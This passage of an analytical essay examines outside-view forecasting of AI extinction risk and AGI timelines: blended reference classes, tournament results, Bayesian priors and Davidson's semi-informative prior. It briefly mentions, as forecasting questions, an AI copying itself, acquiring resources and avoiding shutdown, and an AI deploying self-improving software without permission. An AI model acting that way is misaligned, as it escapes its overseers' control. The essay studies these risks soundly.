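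All of these limits assume that the list of classes is complete. Any weight on "none of these" loosens them, and a weight of 20% would turn the study's overall average of 3.75% into a range from 3% to 23%. One reader of the study thought AI differed overwhelmingly from the listed cases, because a superhuman AI might threaten all carbon-based life, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to keep its machinery from corroding. A reader who finds that plausible will put most of the weight on "none of these", and the listed classes will then barely constrain the forecast.

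### Objections to the weights

An equally weighted average depends on how the forecaster divides up the cases. With one class of known threats and one of newly capable species, equal weights give 3.3%. If the forecaster splits the threats into natural and man-made ones, each with a rate of about 0.005%, the average of the three classes falls to 2.2%, although nothing about AI or the historical record has changed. Freitas-Groff gives near-duplicates less weight for this reason, but he has to judge which figures are duplicates. Some of his classes also overlap. He lists synthetic biology and nanotechnology among the known threats, but each could also count as a threatening invention.

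A commenter on *Multitudinous outside views* argued that the first problem is that the set of possible classes has no clear limit. Someone forecasting Tesla's share price could use any subset of all listed companies over any period, and even ten companies give 1,023 possible subsets for each period. The commenter pointed out that forecasters choose among the few classes that come to mind, which depend on their past experience. Forecasters should therefore be less sure of the blend than the figures suggest, but how much less depends on how many classes they haven't considered, which is unknown.

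Which classes are missing may depend on who chooses them. People who have read a lot about AI risk will think of animal extinctions and nuclear weapons, and economists will think of electricity and the steam engine. If each group carefully averages the classes it finds natural, the two groups will still disagree. Adding more classes chosen by the same group would not help, because they would probably share the same bias.

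Another commenter on the same post preferred a weighted blend to an unweighted one, because some models fit the case badly, give fragile results or largely repeat one another. The commenter noted that such weighting sometimes leaves practically one model in the blend. The forecaster is then back to choosing a single class. A third reader complained that the post did not explain how to choose between outside views, and later offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem by the end of 2021.

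Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing, but that a forecaster needs a useful model of the subject before reference classes can help much. He thought averaging several models works better than relying on one, but not as well as working out what can be learned from each. He also warned that a more elaborate method can make people too confident. Some people forecasting COVID deaths began with a simple trend that they knew was wrong, and allowed plenty of room for error. Then they built an epidemiological model, ran it a hundred times with different infection rates, and trusted its narrower range of results. Deaths could fall outside that range when schools reopened or people changed their behaviour. A figure of 3.75% for the chance of human extinction can encourage the same overconfidence.

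Manheim comes close to conceding that blending is an inside view under another name, admitting in *Multitudinous outside views* that if the choice of outside view is subjective, it begins to look like "inside-views all the way down". Similarly, the weights, the definition of a capable species and the speed of AI in the 2023 study all rest on beliefs about how AI will work. But a forecaster who holds such beliefs can still learn from the record, as in the Tesla example, so calling blending an inside view shows that it depends on those beliefs but not that it is redundant.

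The charge of answer-driven selection is harder to answer, since a forecaster who wants a particular result can adjust the weights instead of the classes. With only two classes and two pooling rules, the estimates in the table of worked examples range from 0.011% to 6%. A blend also looks more impartial than a single class, which could make a biased forecast more persuasive. Freitas-Groff offers some protection by publishing his weights and inviting readers to copy the spreadsheet and change them. Readers can then check whether a conclusion holds under every reasonable set of weights or depends on one. This makes his motives matter less, although it doesn't show that he chose the weights without regard to the result.

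### Freitas-Groff on reference class tennis

In the study, Freitas-Groff calls the complaint that each side will keep proposing classes informative but "not all that damning". He says that some classes will seem more plausible than others, even when there are many to choose from, and that the spread of their rates is evidence about what forecast would be reasonable. He adds that the exercise shows which classes a person must rely on to get a high or a low figure.

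An appeal to plausibility won't persuade someone who finds different classes plausible. The spread of rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the classes rather than sampling them at random. If most of them have low rates, that may be because low-rate classes are easier to count. No invention or asteroid has killed everybody, and if one had, no human would have survived to record it. Freitas-Groff notes this problem for natural threats, though he thinks it matters less for recent man-made ones.

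His point about which classes drive the forecast is much stronger. After going through all of them, he concludes that only one class, the share of megafauna that died out after humans arrived, gives a chance of extinction well above the low double digits. Anyone who uses past cases to put the risk at 50% therefore has to defend that comparison, explaining why humans are a better guide than the other apes and why mammoths are a better guide than the many smaller species that survived. To put the risk below 1 in 10,000, a person has to explain why the comparison deserves almost no weight.

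Sharing a spreadsheet improves on the 2010 exchange, in which Yudkowsky, Hanson and taw each had a reference class but no way to compare them. Two people who use the same spreadsheet can find the cell that accounts for most of their disagreement, and may discover that they agree about asteroids, recalls and past inventions. Their remaining disagreement is about AI, such as whether it would compete with people for land and energy as humans competed with other large animals. Freitas-Groff accepts that reference classes can't settle such questions, and describes the classes as the start of a conversation rather than the end.

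## What superforecasters do, and how their AI forecasts have fared

Defenders of outside views can also point to superforecasters as people who use the method well. Superforecasters start from base rates and adjust them, and tournament organisers have scored their forecasts. If people who work this way are unusually accurate, then choosing a reference class can be reliable even if it is a matter of judgment. How much this supports outside views about AI depends on the kinds of question that were scored. A few of the questions about AI that superforecasters answered in 2022 have now resolved.

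### The practice and its record

Tetlock, who has studied superforecasters for years, recommends a routine of roughly five steps. Suppose someone had asked in 2022 when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students.

1. Split the question into parts that are easier to estimate. A developer has to build a system that can write proofs, and has to care enough about the contest to enter it.
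2. Find a base rate for each part, such as how long programs took to get from amateur to champion level at chess and Go.
3. Adjust for the particulars, such as how fast language models were improving at school mathematics.
4. Compare the result with estimates reached in other ways, including those of forecasters who used a different class.
5. Update as news arrives, usually by small amounts, and check the forecast against the outcome.

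The second step, choosing a reference class, takes the same judgment of similarity as any other outside view, since somebody has to decide that writing a proof is like playing chess. The defense relies on the fifth step, scoring the forecasts. Someone who keeps choosing classes badly, or choosing them to suit a wish, will score badly over a few hundred questions, so a good score is evidence that a forecaster isn't picking classes to get a preferred answer.

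Most of those scores come from short-range questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that research on this kind of forecasting has mainly covered geopolitical events no more than two years ahead. In one six-year comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Tetlock and several colleagues also studied forecasts of slow-moving variables in world politics. On 25-year forecasts, experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates for at least some types of question, but they were much less accurate than on forecasts of two years or less.

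Yudkowsky's requirement that new cases be drawn from the same bag as the old ones also applies to the superforecasters' record. He describes those who did well by extrapolating as taking a series that had followed a straight line for twenty years, extending it another five with the same margin of error, and then adjusting. A forum commenter noted that most people have read about geopolitics all their lives and that its events have fairly clear reference classes, neither of which was true of AI in 2022.

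Critics who make this objection accept that superforecasters' methods are sound and their track record is real. They deny only that accuracy on one kind of question is evidence of accuracy on another, and that claim can be checked against AI forecasts whose outcomes are now known.

### The persuasion tournament

The largest set of such forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* credits the superforecasters with a record of accuracy "over short time horizons". Participants worked through four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They made their last changes on 31 October, a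 month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every extinction risk in the tournament, but the gap was much wider for AI, and months of discussion did little to narrow it.

Forecasters had no agreed reference class for AI, but they did have one for natural plagues. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander notes that centuries of data on natural plagues give a base rate of about 25% per century, or about 20% for the years to 2100. Forecasters can start from that figure and argue about how much modern medicine should lower it.

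Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other topics, was too little time to absorb them. Other readers suspected that the experts talked mostly to people who agreed with them. Either would explain why opinions hadn't changed, even if there was no deep disagreement about method, so the institute ran a second study to test these explanations.

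### Two starting points

Rosenberg, Karger and their co-authors brought 22 people together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of these were superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of this second group. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

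The participants argued in an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments much as that side would have put them. The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%.

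The discussion contributed little even to that small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI. One of the six, however, cited a better understanding of how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose. A historical record therefore changed a forecast within the group most inclined to compare AI with a new species. This is only one case, but if the charge of redundancy were correct, there would be none.

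Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the two sides' different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary: that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, as the sceptics thought, or that humans would go on living beside something smarter than themselves.

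Concerned participants often said that base rates are a poor guide to a technology so different, and preferred to argue about how AI would work. But they also started from a reference class, the one that produced the highest figures in Freitas-Groff's study. So both groups took an outside view, and eight weeks of moderated discussion did not settle which one to use.

The two sides also split the question differently. A concerned participant, whom the study calls Teshi, described the sceptics' habit as listing the events that extinction requires and multiplying their probabilities:

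P(extinction) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C) × P(D)

Teshi's own side listed the events that survival requires:

P(survival) = P(X) × P(Y) × P(Z)

If each of the four steps to extinction has a 20% chance, the risk of extinction is 0.16%. If each of the three steps to survival has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 51% and the risk of extinction is 49%. The two risk estimates differ by a factor of about 300, though none of the individual probabilities looks extreme.

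Both formulas are correct if each probability takes the earlier steps as given and the list contains only necessary events. The second condition is the difficult one. A list of steps to extinction usually describes one route, so the forecaster has to add the others, and a list of steps to survival may include safeguards that people could do without. The forecaster also relies on a general impression of the subject to decide which outcome needs a list of conditions and which happens by default, although splitting a question is supposed to reduce that reliance. A presupposition about AI can therefore enter the forecast before anyone has looked for a base rate.

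The disagreement was smaller over longer periods. The study also covered a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, a halving of the population, and very low human well-being.

| Period | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

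The rows do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics thus took the slow pace of history largely as a reason to expect the danger later, and their estimate of its total size was not far below the concerned group's.

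Extinction was an exception. The concerned group gave a median 12% chance that an AI would deliberately wipe out humanity by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics also doubted that an AI would want to do so and stressed how hard it is to kill everybody.

### The forecasts that have come due

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities they had put on four AI results that came about, from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

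| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' average for the four was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%. Superforecasters had expected the first Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and experts in 2030.

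An event with a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 times. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to excuse, but they are not four separate mistakes. The participants underestimated how fast language models would improve, and that one error would lower all four forecasts.

Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than superforecasters and experts had predicted. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

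On all six of these questions the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen and carbon capture, but less accurate on AI. A general expectation that technology moves slowly would produce this pattern, and most sceptics later began the 2023 study with a similar expectation. If that is the explanation, the superforecasters relied on the same reference class for both subjects, and it worked for climate but not for AI. Six questions are too few to be sure of this explanation.

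A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, about the distance from the middle of a group to its third percentile. Among participants, the gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of an advantage over the no-change rule but none over trend extrapolation.

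One could read this as support for outside views, because extending a trend is about the crudest outside view there is. It is weaker support for the practice Tetlock recommends, since the splitting, adjusting and comparing did not measurably improve on the trend line. But the institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Yudkowsky had already granted that outside views work on such questions.

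The errors in the AI forecasts are evidence against the reference classes or adjustments that people used in 2022, not against every possible outside view. Forecasters in the 2021 contest on AI test scores had also guessed too low, so anyone who used that contest as the reference class would have raised the 2022 estimates. The errors support the critics' claim that the choice of class matters in practice, and they also show that results can reveal a poor choice within three years.

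### From short-range accuracy to extinction by 2100

The tournament could help settle the larger dispute if participants who were more accurate on near-term questions tended toward a particular view of extinction risk. To check, the institute divided participants into four groups by their scores on the resolved questions and compared the groups' forecasts for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

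The superforecasters' record does not support their low figure for extinction from AI, because the more accurate participants did not favour low figures over high ones. The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI test results do not support their higher figure either. With only 38 questions, a weak link between accuracy and extinction forecasts could have gone unnoticed, but using the scores to support either side requires a link that the data do not show.

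A few months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

Waiting until 2100 would not help much. Alexander points out that survival would hardly distinguish someone who had said 3% from someone who had said 0.4%. With the tournament's medians, survival has a probability of 97% on the experts' forecast and 99.62% on the superforecasters', so observing it favours the superforecasters by a ratio of

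0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would then assign a 50.7% probability to the superforecasters being right. By the same arithmetic, the Olympiad result favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. It is much stronger evidence about which group to trust than seventy-five years of survival would be, but it tests only their views on AI progress.

AI progress has some bearing on extinction forecasts, because several sceptics gave the lack of time before 2100 as a reason for their low forecasts. How much they should revise them depends on whether the earlier error is applied as a number of years or as a proportion. In 2022 superforecasters expected the gold medal to take thirteen years, and it took less than three. Subtracting ten years from the sceptics' date of 2450 gives 2440, while shortening the wait by the same proportion, a factor of between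 four and five, gives about 2120. The record doesn't show which correction is right, or whether an error about school mathematics justifies any correction to a forecast about power.

To find better short-term tests, participants in the 2023 study proposed about 250 events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, they estimated how the event would change their forecast for 2100. One of the best tests was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic thought this 1% likely and the median concerned participant 25%. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts for 2100 from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most questions about AI's abilities or its near-term economic effects would narrow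 it even less.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot expect to change that figure much. If *q* is the chance that they will later put it at 1% or more, then

*q* × 1% ≤ 0.1%

so *q* can be at most 10%. However, this limit leaves room for large changes after an unlikely event, and some sceptics did not use the room. One of them, with a forecast of 0.1%, considered the possibility that by 2030 an AI would, without being asked, write software better at writing AI software and deploy it without permission. This sceptic gave the event a 10% chance, so consistency would have allowed a conditional forecast as high as 1%. The actual answer was 0.12%.

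A forecast that stays near 0.1% through an event like that depends heavily on its starting point. The sceptic may have good reasons that would still hold after the event, such as the difficulty of killing everyone. But a good record on questions about the next two years doesn't show that those reasons are sound, because they concern something the forecaster has never had to predict.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who are accurate over five to eight years view existential risk differently from those who are not. If they do, superforecasting would be a better guide to 2100 than it is now, though 2100 would still be seventy years beyond the questions resolved in 2030.

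### Whether agreement among superforecasters is evidence

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought the sceptics had an easier task, because they could say that nothing like this had ever happened, while the concerned side needed an argument with several steps to explain why the future would depart from the past. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for their length. If such an argument fails to persuade a group of clever people with good predictive records, this reader said, that is an extremely strong signal that it isn't good enough.

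How strong the signal is depends on how independently those people judged. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as informative as that of a smaller number of fully independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the errors of the tournament's 80 superforecasters have a correlation of 0.1, their forecasts are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces that number to 2. Nobody can measure the correlation for forecasts of extinction, since the errors are unknown, but the tournament gives some idea of it for shorter-term questions. Taking the median made those forecasts considerably more accurate, so individual errors must have partly cancelled out. On the AI questions, however, the typical errors of both groups ran in the same direction, and averaging cannot remove errors like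 that.

Superforecasters' forecasts about extinction are likely to be highly correlated, because these forecasters have succeeded in tournaments that reward people for starting from the base rate and moving away from it cautiously. The sceptics in the 2023 study also shared the starting point that change is slow. If eighty people adopt the same reference class because it has worked well for them on elections and wars, their agreement shows that the class is popular among good forecasters, but it adds little to the reasons any one of them could give for using it on AI.

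The study also shows how much each side relied on the opinions of people like themselves. Of the events that might happen by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was superforecasters becoming worried about AI. For the concerned group, one of the two most informative was several well-known alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, halving their own estimates of the risk. That news would not have changed the median sceptic's forecast at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably took a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that convincing evidence had turned up. This is a sensible way to learn from others, but it also means that a group's forecasts can stay unchanged while each member waits for the others to change theirs.

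The concerned participants' agreement has the same weakness, made worse by recruitment, because the organisers found them largely through one funder and a community in which worry about AI is common. The organisers also chose the two groups because they disagreed with each other, so the gap between their medians is not evidence of what forecasters or AI researchers in general think.

The sceptics agreed less than their median suggests. Their first forecasts ran from 0.0000001% to 3%, a thirty-million-fold range. They all thought the chance was low, but a government deciding how much to spend on the risk would act very differently at the two ends of that range. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, presents the figures from experts and accurate forecasters as a reference point for debate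 and says that "they might both be wrong".

Samotsvety, a group known for its results in forecasting competitions, also reached different answers from the tournament's superforecasters. In a discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one commenter thought the gap between the two groups' AI forecasts was large enough to suggest a real disagreement, although they had answered differently worded questions. The commenter guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology. If so, people with the same training in base rates reached very different forecasts from the tournament's once they had studied how AI works.

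## Using an outside view as a humility prior

The two sides of the 2023 study barely changed their views because each kept returning to its own starting point. Many defenders of outside views would say that both sides expected too much of a base rate. These defenders treat a base rate as a humility prior, a cautious starting probability that the forecaster must then adjust in response to arguments about the specific case. On this view, the forecaster doesn't need to find the right reference class at the outset, because later evidence can correct a poor choice. The defense works only if the starting probability was based at least partly on past cases and evidence can change it.

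### How far an argument can move a prior

Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. Let *H* be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, and let *E* be the event that a careful listener finds an argument for *H* convincing. In odds form the rule is

P(*H* | *E*) / P(not *H* | *E*) = P(*H*) / P(not *H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

The odds of a claim after hearing an argument for it equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the argument would convince the listener if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would if the claim were false. A prior of 1% is odds of 1:99. If the argument is ten times more likely to convince the listener when the claim is true, the new odds are 10:99, or about 9%.

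An argument in which the listener sees no flaw may still justify only a small update, because the likelihood ratio depends on how easily false arguments of the same kind convince the listener. Since P(*E* | *H*) can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by P(*E* | not *H*). If three in ten false arguments about the distant future would convince this listener, the ratio is at most 3.3, and a 1% prior rises to no more than about 3.3%. This limit is the same whether the argument concludes that catastrophe is likely or that it is certain. To reach even odds from 1%, the listener needs a ratio of 99, which is possible only if false arguments of this kind convince them at most about one time in a hundred.

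Two independent arguments with a ratio of ten each would also be enough, since together they multiply the odds by a hundred. But arguments about AI are seldom independent. If two arguments both assume that a capable system will seek power, and that assumption is wrong, both can be convincing and false.

The reference class problem also arises here, on a smaller scale, because a forecaster has to pick a set of past arguments to estimate how often false arguments convince people. Failed prophecies of doom suggest a high rate of false alarms, while warnings by specialists about their own technology might suggest a lower one.

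### Cluster thinking and common sense

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky made a general case for limiting the weight of uncertain arguments. In what he calls sequence thinking, a person builds one model of a decision, makes a best guess at each part and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits how much any uncertain one can count. Under cluster thinking, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. The limit on the likelihood ratio is one way to justify this rule.

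Karnofsky gives the example of Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Hanson lists ten propositions and gives each a probability between 50% and 80%. If the right probability for just one were 1 in 100,000, or if he left out a condition that unlikely, his conclusion would be badly wrong even if the other guesses were sound. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk man with a chain of reasoning in favour of jumping from a height. The man can't reliably correct for his drunkenness, because he would make the correction with the same impaired judgment, so he does better to follow a fixed rule against strange and drastic acts.

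Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, not to more accurate beliefs, so his essay supports caution in acting on an argument more directly than it supports a 1% forecast. He also grants that sequence thinking is better for understanding a subject deeply, which includes making good predictions in radically unfamiliar contexts, and superhuman AI is about as unfamiliar as a subject can be. He reports that his initial resistance sometimes misled him. Some people's views on the most worrying global catastrophic risks had looked to him like naive chains of logic, but he later decided that those people had done more research than he had realised.

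In *Common sense as a prior*, Nick Beckstead (2013) proposed starting from what a broad group of people, trustworthy by widely accepted signs, would think, which doesn't require a reference class of events. He calls the group's combined standards of reasoning elite common sense. He argues that losing a debate should change little. An ordinary student who accepts evolution would lose an argument with the world's cleverest creationist, but should hardly change his mind, since he knows that somebody could beat him on either side.

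A critic in the essay's comments accepted elite opinion as a starting point but thought that much of the essay treated it as a final verdict. The essay's author answered with an example from quantum physics. About 18% of 33 physicists at one meeting had favoured the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. He started from that figure and thought the arguments he knew multiplied the odds by between 5 and 30, which raised his probability to somewhere between 50% and 85%, so he still ended up siding with the minority.

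But another commenter pointed out that a supporter of a rival interpretation had organised the meeting. At a different meeting, about 37% of the votes (19 of 52) went to many worlds or a closely related interpretation. Applying the same ratios to that figure gives 74% to 95%. So using people instead of events still requires choosing a reference class, although in this case the evidence narrowed the gap created by that choice.

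A more serious difficulty is that in Beckstead's framework the trustworthy group's standards fix the likelihood ratio as well as the prior. A person can't count an observation as strong evidence merely because it seems strong to him. If the group's standards give almost no weight to any theoretical argument about AI, no such argument can move the prior much, and the prior is effectively the forecaster's conclusion. Beckstead thinks the framework is weakest where people won't consider arguments carefully, and he doesn't expect them to try as hard to be accurate when the consequences are far away. Both conditions may well apply to catastrophes that could be decades off.

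### Davidson's prior for the arrival of AGI

The most detailed humility prior for AI concerns when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much research has taken place and that nobody has yet built AGI, which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. He asks how likely this person should think AGI is by 2036.

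He treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The simplest way to estimate that chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, the chance of success is 1/66 in the following year and about 20% by 2036.

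Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Nobody should expect a hugely ambitious project to succeed so quickly. He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, written 1/*N*, and a number of "virtual successes", *v*, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. After *n* failures the chance on the next trial is

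1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years works out as

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability of about 1/300 is equivalent to saying in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years. On that prior, after 64 years without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the next 16 years is 16/379, or 4.2%.

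The reference classes come in when he chooses the 1/300. He uses four of them.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | Above 1/3,000; conservatively 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
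| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The conjectures have the best data but the least in common with AGI. His eleven examples of ambitious technologies have a median completion time of 75 years, but he picked them from fields that succeeded, so he lowers his estimate. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and uses judgment rather than a formula to combine them into a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

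Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that a trial can be a year, a 1% rise in the total amount of research done, or a 1% rise in the computing power used to train the largest system. Research and computing power both grow quickly, so more trials fit into the years before 2036, and the central estimate rises from 4% with yearly trials to 8% for research and 15% for computing power. Davidson combines the versions, allows some chance that AGI is impossible, and arrives at about 8% by 2036, with plausible inputs giving anything from 1% to 18%. His central figure for 2100 is 20%.

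His figures for the calendar-year version make it possible to see how much the record contributes.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.52% |

Tripling a low first guess, from 1/3,000 to 1/1,000, nearly triples the forecast. The 64 years of failure have almost no effect, because someone who expected AGI to take thousands of years isn't surprised that it has taken more than 64, so the charge of redundancy is close to correct in this case. But doubling a high first guess, from 1/100 to 1/50, raises the forecast by only about a third, and the formula can't give more than 20% however optimistic the forecaster was in 1956. The record of failure therefore lowers optimistic forecasts much more than pessimistic ones. Davidson likewise concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong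 evidence for a low forecast, and that anyone below about 5% must have expected a very long wait from the start or be relying on evidence outside the model.

One reader of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's explanation posted on LessWrong, called the prior useless because nobody can say what a first trial at building AGI is. Davidson partly answers this by arguing that the trials are a convenience, and that a forecaster can think directly about how much time or research AGI would take. An even chance of AGI within 299 years is at least a claim that people can discuss. It is still a guess, and the reader was right that nobody has evidence about the first year of research.

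Another limitation is that the calendar-year version ignores progress short of AGI. If nobody had built AGI in Davidson's sense by the end of 2025, this version would have five more failures and five fewer years to go, so its estimated probability of AGI by 2036 would drop from 4.2% to 2.9%. Over the same five years, language models went from struggling with school mathematics to gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The person in isolation would have come to think AGI by 2036 less likely despite this progress.

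The arithmetic behind this is correct, but the model deliberately leaves out any evidence of how close researchers are. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. Now the omission is more likely to make them too low. The computing-power version may hold up better, because it assumed that spending on a single system would reach $1 billion only by 2036, and faster growth in spending fits more trials into the remaining years.

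A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to add the evidence that the prior leaves out. This requires estimating how many times likelier such rapid progress in mathematical reasoning would be if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. If the ratio is ten, a 2.9% probability of AGI by 2036 rises to 23%. People will disagree about the ratio because they disagree about what mathematical reasoning shows about the rest of intelligence, but further tests can inform that question.

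### The same formula for dangerous inventions

Freitas-Groff's estimate from past inventions is a special case of Davidson's formula, with *N* equal to 2 and *v* equal to one half. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimate is 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is 4.5% for a list of ten inventions and 0.6% for a list of eighty. The prior therefore varies about sevenfold depending on which inventions count as threatening.

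The choice of which inventions to count can easily depend on a view of AI. A person who thinks AI could act against its makers may count only inventions that seemed capable of ending humanity, and so get a short list and a high prior. Someone who sees AI as another powerful tool may add explosives, poison gas and pesticides, which makes the list longer and the prior lower. Freitas-Groff reports results for both single inventions and broad categories, and his estimates range from 0.61% to 6.33%, which imply counts of about 81 and 7 respectively.

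He also calculates which extinction rates would make humanity's survival unlikely. If each threatening invention had carried a 5.5% chance of extinction, humanity would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving all 81. With seven categories instead, the rate has to reach 48.7% before survival becomes that unlikely. These limits don't require a starting distribution, but they still depend on the list, and they are loose, since even the longer list can't rule out a 5% chance of extinction per invention.

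Davidson's objection to Laplace's rule also applies to this estimate. Before any data, Freitas-Groff's distribution gives the first threatening invention a 50% chance of killing everyone, which few people would accept. The table compares this distribution with priors that start lower. Every row but the first uses one virtual success.

| Chance given to the first threatening invention | After 10 inventions | After 80 inventions |
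|---|---|---|
| 1/2, Freitas-Groff's prior | 4.5% | 0.62% |
| 1/2, Laplace's rule | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| 1/100 | 0.91% | 0.56% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.099% | 0.093% |

A forecaster can reduce the influence of the first guess only by increasing the influence of the list, and vice versa. If the first guess is 1/1,000, the length of the list hardly matters, but the forecast is little more than the first guess. Starting from one half makes the forecast depend mostly on the record, and the length of the list then matters a great deal.

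### Whether this century is special

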